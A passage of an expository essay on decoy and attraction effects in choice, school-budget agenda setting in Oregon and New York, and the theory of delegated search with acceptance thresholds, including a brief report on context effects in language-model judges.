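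These conditions are reasonable, but they remove much of the effect's practical importance, because real shoppers often have clear preferences and many things to look at. Researchers could also use the conditions to explain away any failure to find the effect if they applied them only after seeing the results. Trendl and colleagues therefore designed a 2021 experiment with films to meet the conditions, and still found an effect of almost exactly zero.

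### When the effect appears or reverses

The attraction effect does not require options to be described in numbers. Researchers have reported it in birds, bees and slime moulds. In people, two of the three experiments in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), by the visualization research group Aviz, gave good evidence for it with scatterplots, and the third was inconclusive.

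Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, suggest that a decoy's effect depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as an amount. A person can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but not that green is twice red. In one experiment, about 1,500 people imagined buying olive oil and saw photographs of two full bottles, a small one and a big one that cost more. The decoy was a third bottle, the same size and price as one of the others but with less oil.

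| Decoy | Chose small full bottle | Chose big full bottle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Small bottle with less oil | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| Big bottle with less oil | 30.1% | 69.9% |

These figures leave out the 24 people who chose a decoy. The shifts of 23 and 27 points are much larger than the average in the 1982 experiment. The effect remained when Brendl and colleagues added price tags, moved the decoy to the side or placed the competitor between the decoy and its target. With attributes such as colour and shape, however, they found repulsion effects in experiments with 6,005 people in total. One possible reason is that two options of the same colour look like members of one category, so the decoy's faults also count against its target. The olive oil purchases were imaginary, and a partly filled bottle at full price is unusually easy to recognize as a bad deal.

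*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, published in December 2025, offers a different explanation for the mixed results. Many perceptual experiments ask people to pick the largest of several rectangles. Suppose the competitor is 5 units wide and 10 tall, the target is 10 wide and 5 tall, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 tall. If people compare width and height separately, the decoy is clearly worse than the target, but it is still wider than the competitor. If they compare area, the decoy is worse than both, at 40 square units against 50 for each of the others. The decoy may therefore not create the intended asymmetry between target and competitor for the people making the choice.

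In its first experiment, 67 students compared shapes two at a time. With specially designed stars, the target beat the decoy much more reliably than the competitor did. With rectangles, this difference was small. A second experiment found a clear attraction effect with three stars arranged in a triangle, although earlier studies had found reversals with rectangles in that arrangement. Rectangles in a triangle produced no overall effect in either direction. A fourth experiment compared rectangles in a line and in a triangle. It again linked the effect to the difference in how reliably the target and the competitor beat the decoy, and also to how easily people could compare each pair.

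This agrees with the two-at-a-time calculation, where the decoy helps only to the extent that it beats the competitor. It could also explain some failures with real products, since a person who tastes half-strength grape drink may prefer cherry to it as readily as they prefer regular grape. But the 2025 experiments used only abstract shapes, so this explanation is still a guess for drinks and films. Researchers could test it by asking people to choose between the decoy and the competitor before running the main experiment.

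### Relative and absolute shares

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect. In the camera experiment, the middle camera's *absolute share*, its share of all choices, rose from 50% to 57%. Its *relative share*, counting only people who chose one of the two original cameras, rose from 50% to 72%. A change in relative share violates IIA, but only a rise in absolute share violates regularity. Such a rise is harder to produce because some people usually choose the new option.

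*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, pooled 29,538 observations of the attraction, similarity and compromise effects. All three effects robustly changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects changed absolute shares only weakly. Adding a third option therefore often shifts the balance between the other two, but it is much less reliable at getting more people to choose one of them. A pooled estimate from published papers may also be too high if researchers were less likely to publish failures. The meta-analysis also found that the effects depend on how the options' attributes are arranged, and that nearly all studies had used the same arrangement.

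An earlier meta-analysis, Heath and Chatterjee's (1995) *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found a similar division. Decoys broke IIA throughout, but broke regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. They typically did not raise the share of lower-quality brands. However, Heath and Chatterjee also tested two populations in a large experiment, and the less traditional one showed the opposite asymmetry.

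### Evidence from diamond sales

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Castillo cites a review of 52 marketing experiments on the effect, only one of which used real incentives. Sales records avoid this problem because the buyers spend their own money.

*Profiting from the Decoy Effect* analysed sales at a leading online jewelry retailer. Diamonds are well suited to studying the decoy effect because a few standard attributes, such as weight and clarity, describe them well, and the site lists thousands at once. Their prices change constantly, so a better diamond sometimes costs no more than a worse one. In an example from UBC Sauder, the business school of the University of British Columbia, a 1.05-carat diamond dominates a one-carat diamond, which then acts as its decoy.

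The study estimated each diamond's *sale hazard*, the rate at which a diamond still on the market sells. It jointly modelled the probability that the market detects a dominance relation and how much faster the dominating diamond then sells. The estimated detection probability was only 11–25%, but detection multiplied the dominating diamond's hazard by 1.8 to 3.2. The decoy effect raised the retailer's gross profit by an estimated 14.3%.

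The multiplier applies only after detection, so the average effect is much smaller. For example, with a detection probability of 20% and a multiplier of 2.5, the average hazard rises by 30%. The low detection rate also supports the argument that people often fail to notice dominance in realistic settings, even when every attribute is on the screen.

Sales data can show that dominating diamonds sell faster than a model of price and quality predicts, but it is harder to show that the decoys are the reason. A diamond usually dominates others because its price is low for its quality, and a bargain should sell quickly even if nobody looks at the worse diamonds. The estimated decoy effect therefore depends on how well the model captures the appeal of a low price. Sales records also don't show which diamonds a buyer compared, so researchers have to infer from the pattern of sales whether buyers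 noticed that one diamond dominated another. The records also don't show whether the buyer would otherwise have bought a different diamond from the same shop, gone elsewhere or bought nothing.

Even a perfect estimate of a decoy's effect on sales would not show whether buyers chose worse. A decoy might lead one buyer to a bargain and distract another from a diamond that would have suited them better. The retailer's profit is little evidence either way, because a seller can gain from steering buyers whether or not it harms them.

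Huber and colleagues had suggested a cleaner test in 1982. A firm could add decoys to a random sample of its mail-order catalogues and compare sales with those from the other catalogues. Random assignment would separate the effect of the decoy from the appeal of a good price, and total sales would show whether the decoy brought in new purchases or only shifted purchases from one product to another. The test would not show whether customers were better off.

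### When the menu should matter

Some menu effects are reasonable. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that no one can tell whether a pattern of choices is reasonable without knowing what the person is trying to do. In one of his examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person prefers tea to going home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person may prefer to go home. This breaks regularity, since adding cocaine has raised the probability of going home. But the person has learned something about the host from the larger menu and is right to take it into account.

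In another of Sen's examples, the menu changes the social meaning of an act. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. Huber and colleagues mention two similar cases from Corbin and Marley. A woman in a small town may avoid a hat if the shop has another like it, because a neighbour could buy the duplicate. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu can order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one.

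The offer of cocaine does not change the value of the evening, but it makes the guest a better judge of that value, which can narrow the selection gap. The second apple does change the value of an action, because taking an apple is polite only if another is left. The best available action therefore improves, even though the two apples are interchangeable. The claim that a decoy cannot move the pool ceiling thus assumes that each option's true value does not depend on the rest of the menu.

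Some attraction effects may be reasonable for the reason Sen gives. A shopper who knows little about beer might reasonably infer from the range on the shelf what prices and qualities are normal. Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may assume at first that every option on a menu is popular, and choose accordingly. But this defence doesn't apply to Castillo's gambles, because the participants knew the exact chance and size of each prize, so another gamble on the menu gave them no new information about either.

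### Language-model judges

Language models used as judges can also be sensitive to the menu. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects in several GPT models. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives each option a probability, on tasks with known answers. When the right answer had a serious rival, adding an option similar to the rival raised the odds of the right answer against that rival by about 10%. This is a similarity effect, and the results ruled out an attraction effect. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost removed the dependence on the menu, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

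## Proposers with their own aims: models and voting records

A seller who adds a decoy to a menu relies on the buyer to judge badly, but a proposer who controls the whole menu can gain at the chooser's expense even when the chooser judges perfectly. The formulas for random draws don't cover this case, because the proposer picks each candidate knowing how the chooser will respond.

### One budget or the fallback

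In many American school districts, a board proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the district gets a fallback budget set by a rule the board can't change. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out what happens when the board wants the largest budget it can get and knows what the voters want.

Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 100, and a budget that is 20 too high is exactly as bad for this voter as one that is 20 too low. With a fallback of Q, the voter accepts a proposal E if

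|E − 100| ≤ |Q − 100|.

When Q is below 100, the largest acceptable proposal is therefore 200 − Q.

| Fallback | Budget the board obtains | Voter's loss under the fallback | Voter's loss under the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 (no larger budget passes) | 20 | 20 |

In every row, the voter chooses correctly and ends up exactly as well off as under the fallback. The selection gap is zero, so better judgment can't help. With a fallback of 0, the whole loss of 100 is a generation shortfall, because the board never offers the budget the voter wants.

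The same formula applies to a whole electorate if every voter has this kind of symmetric loss. Each voter then prefers the proposal if their ideal lies above the midpoint between the proposal and the fallback, so the largest budget that half of them accept puts the midpoint at the median ideal. Romer and Rosenthal also prove that if the fallback is below the median ideal and the tax system stays the same, lowering the fallback never lowers the budget the board obtains. This result is more general because it requires only that each voter likes a budget less the further it is above or below their ideal.

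So a law that lets the board spend 80 without asking anyone can leave voters better off than one that requires their approval for every dollar. Romer and Rosenthal therefore doubted a proposal before the US Congress for "zero-base" budgeting, which would have made federal programs justify their whole budget afresh every five years. If the alternative to an agency's proposal is no agency at all, legislators may approve more than they otherwise would.

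The voter gains nothing only if the board wants more than the voter will accept. With a fallback of 0, a board whose ideal is 150 would propose 150, and the voter's loss would be 50 instead of 100.

### What happened in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its fallbacks varied widely and current boards had not chosen them. Each district could levy only a base amount without voters' approval. This base was related to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Many districts had little or no base. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of 303 districts had none and had to ask voters for a levy every year.

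Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Boards with a fallback just below that level proposed 14.3% more spending than boards just above it, after allowing for differences in income, tax cost and family size. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), summarising the Oregon research in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, report that boards that held no vote spent over 99% of their fallback. The model predicts this too, since a board with a fallback above the median ideal can't win a larger budget and doesn't want a smaller one.

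Between those extremes, the evidence is less favorable. Above the closure threshold, a 10% higher fallback was associated with about 1.8% *more* proposed spending, whereas the simple formula predicts less. Ladha and colleagues note that the effect could go either way if boards are unsure who will vote. Another possible explanation is that districts that spent heavily in 1916 still preferred expensive schools. By these estimates, a district with a fallback of about twice the threshold would spend as much as one that faced closure. The Oregon figures are therefore much stronger evidence that the threat of closure raises spending than that spending falls steadily as the fallback rises.

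The threat was carried out in the town of Sandy in 1985. A levy that would have cost the average homeowner an extra $14 failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

Voters also seem to have misjudged their fallback. State aid averaged $229 per student and would have continued after a no vote, but voters behaved as if almost none of it existed. If they had taken it into account, nearly every district would have been above the closure threshold. This kind of mistake can leave voters worse off than the true fallback would. Suppose a voter with an ideal of 100 has a fallback of 80 but believes it is 40. The board can then get 160 approved, which is 60 away from the voter's ideal, while the true fallback is only 20 away. The difference of 40 is a selection gap.

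Voting no didn't usually bring a much better offer. The first proposal failed in 42 of the 111 districts. For the second vote, 16 of those boards proposed the same budget, three raised it slightly, and 23 cut it, but only 10 cut it by more than 2%. All 42 districts passed a budget by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that later votes bring out more supporters and that some opponents change sides as closure approaches. They found no clear sign that boards learned from a defeat, although they had few repeat votes to study.

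### Raising the fallback, or lengthening the ballot

In May 1987, Oregon's voters changed the fallback for school districts whose levies failed. A constitutional amendment let these districts continue with the last levy that voters had approved. It passed with 55.5% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. By late September, 37 districts had used this "safety net", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987).

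Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared budgets before the change with those from 1987 to 1990, when the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that this safety net sharply limited boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of districts with different histories, because one statewide vote raised the fallback in every district where it had been low.

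A fallback tied to last year's budget also protects whatever the board has already won. In the example, a board that obtained 200 under the old rule would now have a fallback of 200. The budget would stay there, since the board couldn't get more and voters couldn't reduce it. Because the rule ignored inflation, the budget's real value would slowly fall, reaching the voter's ideal of 100 after about 18 years at 4% inflation.

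Boards could also have helped voters by offering more than one budget, but the model implies that they shouldn't want to. Against a fallback of 0, a lone proposal of 200 passes. If the board adds a proposal of 150, the voter prefers that one, and the board loses 50. A board that only wanted to find out what voters preferred would not have this reason to offer just one budget. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) tests this prediction against boards' behavior in Oregon elections from 1980 to 1983, when the rules changed abruptly. It also tests the prediction that when two budgets are on the same ballot, voters will oppose the second more.

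### Large and small districts in New York

New York's fallback was less harsh. If voters rejected a budget, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget that kept the schools open but might cut activities such as interscholastic sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76, all of which had to hold at least one vote.

A board that asks for as much as it can get should win by very little, because a comfortable majority means it could have asked for more. On average, 63% of voters approved the first proposal, so many boards evidently asked for less than they could get. Small districts tended to pass their budgets by overwhelming margins, while the yes vote in large districts averaged close to 50%. Romer and colleagues estimated an expected yes vote of 65% in a district with 500 students, 50% in one with about 6,900, and 44% in one with 20,000. A district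 with 10,000 students also spent 9.6% more per student than a similar one with 1,000.

Large districts therefore look more like the model, but their votes may be closer because their voters probably disagree more. Suppose a board proposes the median ideal of 100 and the fallback is 80. Everyone with an ideal above 90 votes yes. If ideals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, that is 84% of voters. If the standard deviation is 40, it is only 60%. A board that wants as much as possible would propose 120 and get 50% in either case. So a close vote may come from an ambitious board or from a more divided electorate.

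The records can't separate these explanations. Romer and colleagues could not measure the fallback in districts that passed their budgets, and a fallback near the median voter's ideal also produces a close vote. They concluded that size probably had its main effect through voters' disagreement rather than boards' ambition.

The clearest sign that boards were pushing against a limit is that fewer people voted yes where a board proposed more than the district's income and tax costs would predict. In an average district, a proposal 11% higher than expected turned a predicted win with 53.4% of the vote into a narrow loss. The first vote failed in 142 districts, and 60 ended up on a contingency budget. This pattern shows that voters constrained the boards, but not how far the approved budgets exceeded the voters' ideal, which nobody observed directly in New York or Oregon.

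### Delegated search

Many proposers can offer only what they find, unlike a school board, which can name any figure. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study a *principal* who relies on an *agent* to search. For example, two companies that want to merge (the agent) look for ways to structure the deal, then propose one to a regulator (the principal). The agent finds n candidates, each with one value for the principal and another for the agent. The principal sees only the candidate the agent proposes and can accept or reject it, but cannot pay the agent for a better one. If the principal rejects it, both get zero.

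Without restrictions, the agent proposes its own favorite. The principal can do better by announcing beforehand which proposals it will accept. The agent then proposes its favorite among the acceptable candidates, since any of these is better for it than nothing. If the principal accepts only candidates whose value to it meets a suitable threshold, it can expect at least half the value it would get from seeing all n candidates and choosing the best, however badly the two sides' interests conflict.

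To see why, let xᵢ be the value of candidate i to the principal and x* the highest of these values. Set the threshold θ at the median of x*, so that at least one candidate exceeds θ with probability 1/2. (If ties make that impossible, accepting or rejecting candidates exactly at the threshold still gives the result.) The principal's expected payoff has two parts:

1. With probability 1/2, the agent has something acceptable to propose, and it is worth at least θ. This contributes θ/2.
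2. With probability at least 1/2, all the candidates other than i fall short of the threshold. If i exceeds it, the agent then has to propose i, and the principal gets the full excess over θ. Over all the candidates, this contributes at least half the sum of the expected excesses.

Together, these give

E[payoff] ≥ ½·(θ + Σ E[max(xᵢ − θ, 0)]) ≥ ½·E[x*].

The last step holds because the best candidate can't exceed θ by more than all the excesses added together.

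The argument comes from *prophet inequalities*, which compare a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next, while the prophet knows them all in advance. A gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold expects at least half as much as the prophet. In delegated search, if we list the candidates from the agent's favorite to its least favorite, the agent proposes the first acceptable one, as the gambler takes the first prize above the threshold.

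The next table shows the principal's expected payoffs in an extreme example. The candidates' values to the principal are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the agent always prefers the worse of any two.

| Candidates found | No threshold | Median threshold | Best threshold | Principal sees all the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 48.2 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
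| 100 | 1.0 | 49.8 | 95.5 | 99.0 |

A longer search helps the principal if the threshold is suitable, but hurts if there is no threshold, because it gives the agent more bad candidates to choose from. The best threshold rises from 41 for two candidates to 77 for ten and 95 for a hundred. The median threshold is too strict in this example, but it guarantees half for any set of values.

The guarantee assumes that the candidates are independent, that no candidate is worth less than zero to either side, and that the principal can check what a proposal is worth. The principal must also know how many candidates the agent examines and how their values to the principal are distributed, but need not know what they are worth to the agent. If the two sides' values are independent of each other and ties have probability zero, a threshold guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the principal can also see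 the proposal's value to the agent, a rule whose standard depends on that value guarantees (1 − 6/n) × 74.5%, which approaches 74.5% in a long search.

In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half the value of seeing all the candidates. Suppose almost every candidate is worth about 1 to the principal, but a rare one is worth 1,000, and the agent has one chance in a thousand of finding it. Seeing all the candidates would be worth about 2 on average. If the agent prefers the ordinary candidates, a principal who accepts them gets about 1. Accepting only the rare candidate also gives an average of about 1, because the agent usually has nothing acceptable to propose.

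Half of x* may still be very little if the agent has searched in the wrong place.

### Why the threshold must come first

The threshold works only if the agent believes the principal will enforce it. Suppose the principal in the example with two candidates announces a threshold of 41, and the agent proposes a candidate worth 30. The principal gets nothing by rejecting it, so will accept it if free to reconsider. An agent who expects this will ignore the threshold and propose its favorite, and the principal's expected payoff falls from 55.2 to 33.3.

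A principal with a good fallback can credibly reject proposals without committing to a threshold in advance. If the fallback is worth 41, the principal has no reason to accept a proposal worth less. The expected payoff rises to 62.3, higher than with the committed threshold, because the principal now gets 41 instead of nothing when no candidate qualifies. The principal gains over the fallback because the agent can propose only what it has found. The voter in the school example does not, because the school board can choose a budget that leaves the voter exactly indifferent.

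### When the agent must decide as options arrive

Job candidates and investments may not wait while an agent completes a search. Braun, Hahn and colleagues, in *Delegated Online Search*, study an agent who sees one option per round and must propose it at once or lose it. They give this example with two rounds:

| Round | Chance of appearing | Value to agent | Value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|
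| 1 | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 16 | 4 |

A principal searching alone would take the option worth 8 if it appeared and otherwise wait for round 2, for an expected payoff of 5. But if the principal is willing to accept the last option, the agent always waits, because a 25% chance of 16 is worth 4 to the agent, more than the 3 available in round 1. The principal then gets at most 4.

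The principal does best by accepting only the option worth 8 in round 1 and only the first option in round 2. The agent no longer has a reason to pass over the 8, and the principal's expected payoff is 4.25. The principal must therefore refuse an option worth 4 in round 2 only because the agent likes it too much.

With many rounds, this problem can remove almost all the value of delegation. Braun and colleagues prove that the guarantee falls from half to the order of 1/n. The principal can always secure 1/n by accepting proposals only from the most promising round, and in the worst cases no rule does much better. Allowing k proposals instead of one raises the guarantee only to the order of k/n. The full version of the paper, *Delegated Online Search* (2022), achieves this with a rule that ends the search with nothing unless the agent makes a proposal in each of k consecutive rounds.

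These worst cases require enormous differences between the agent's best and worst payoffs, which give the agent a reason to keep waiting. If its best payoff is at most α times its worst, the guarantee is of order (log log α)/(log α) for large α, however many rounds there are. The principal also does better when the two sides value each option similarly.

### Rival agents and repeated dealings

Competition can replace some of the knowledge needed to set a threshold. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) considers agents who each propose something and get nothing unless the principal picks their proposal. If all the agents know what their rivals have found, the principal can take the best proposal and get at least the best option held by the second-best agent. Suppose three research groups apply for one grant, and their best projects are worth 90, 70 and 40 to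 the funder. The first group may prefer a project of its own worth only 50, but it would then lose to the second group, so it proposes something worth at least 70.

The funder doesn't need to know in advance how good the projects are likely to be. With only one group, a funder who lacks that knowledge may get an arbitrarily small share of the best project's value. But competition between groups does little to protect the funder if one group holds all the good projects. It can also fail when the groups can't see one another's projects. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct a case in which every group proposes its worst project for the funder, and none can gain by changing its proposal alone.

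Bechtel and Dughmi (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, find that having many agents helps mainly because the principal can set a high threshold and still be fairly sure that someone will meet it, rather than because the agents compete. When k agents have equally promising sets of options, a simple threshold guarantees a share of the best option's value that approaches 100% as k grows, with a shortfall of order (ln k)/k at most. The same guarantee holds even if the agents try to harm the principal instead of competing to win, provided they still make acceptable proposals. If one agent holds every valuable option, the guarantee falls to half of the best option's value.

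This doesn't contradict the result of Hajiaghayi and colleagues. Bechtel and Dughmi's principal knows enough about the agents' options to set a good threshold, while the funder in the grant example relies on competition between the groups.

A principal who deals with the same agent many times can try to learn the right threshold. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this works well against an agent who thinks only about the current round. If the agent has the same options every time, the principal can keep demanding more than the last proposal offered until no option qualifies. The principal then knows the best option the agent can offer and can insist on it.

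A patient agent can defeat this strategy. Suppose it has one option worth 30 to the principal and 10 to itself, and another worth 90 to the principal and 5 to itself. It can hide the second option by proposing nothing whenever the threshold exceeds 30. It earns nothing for a few rounds, then 10 per round instead of 5. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no learning rule can reliably keep the principal's average loss per round close to zero against an agent who values future rounds as much as the present one. If the agent cares less about later rounds, the principal can make deception unprofitable by delaying its response to proposals, but the guarantee also depends on how small the agent's payoffs can be.

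### What a chooser can change

A chooser who can't generate options can still influence what others propose. In the school example, the voter wants 100 but gets 200 because the fallback is 0. Raising the fallback to 80 brings the budget down to 120, even if the voter knows nothing about the board. But someone has to provide the better fallback, and one set above 100 would keep the budget higher than the voter wants.

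A threshold could do even better, because if the voter could make a binding promise to reject any budget over 100, the board would propose exactly 100. On election day, however, a voter choosing between 110 and closed schools will want to break that promise. The limit therefore has to be hard to undo, like a constitutional cap on spending. A cap set too low also does harm, since a limit of 60 would keep the budget 40 below the 100 this voter prefers.

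If others could add budgets to the ballot, and each board gained only if its own budget won, the boards would undercut each other and push the result towards 100. A second board that just wanted high spending would let the first board's 200 pass. Romer and Rosenthal point out that an open agenda has its own drawback. With a fallback on the ballot, there may be no budget that beats every alternative, so voting can cycle without reaching a decision, whereas a single proposer always produces one.
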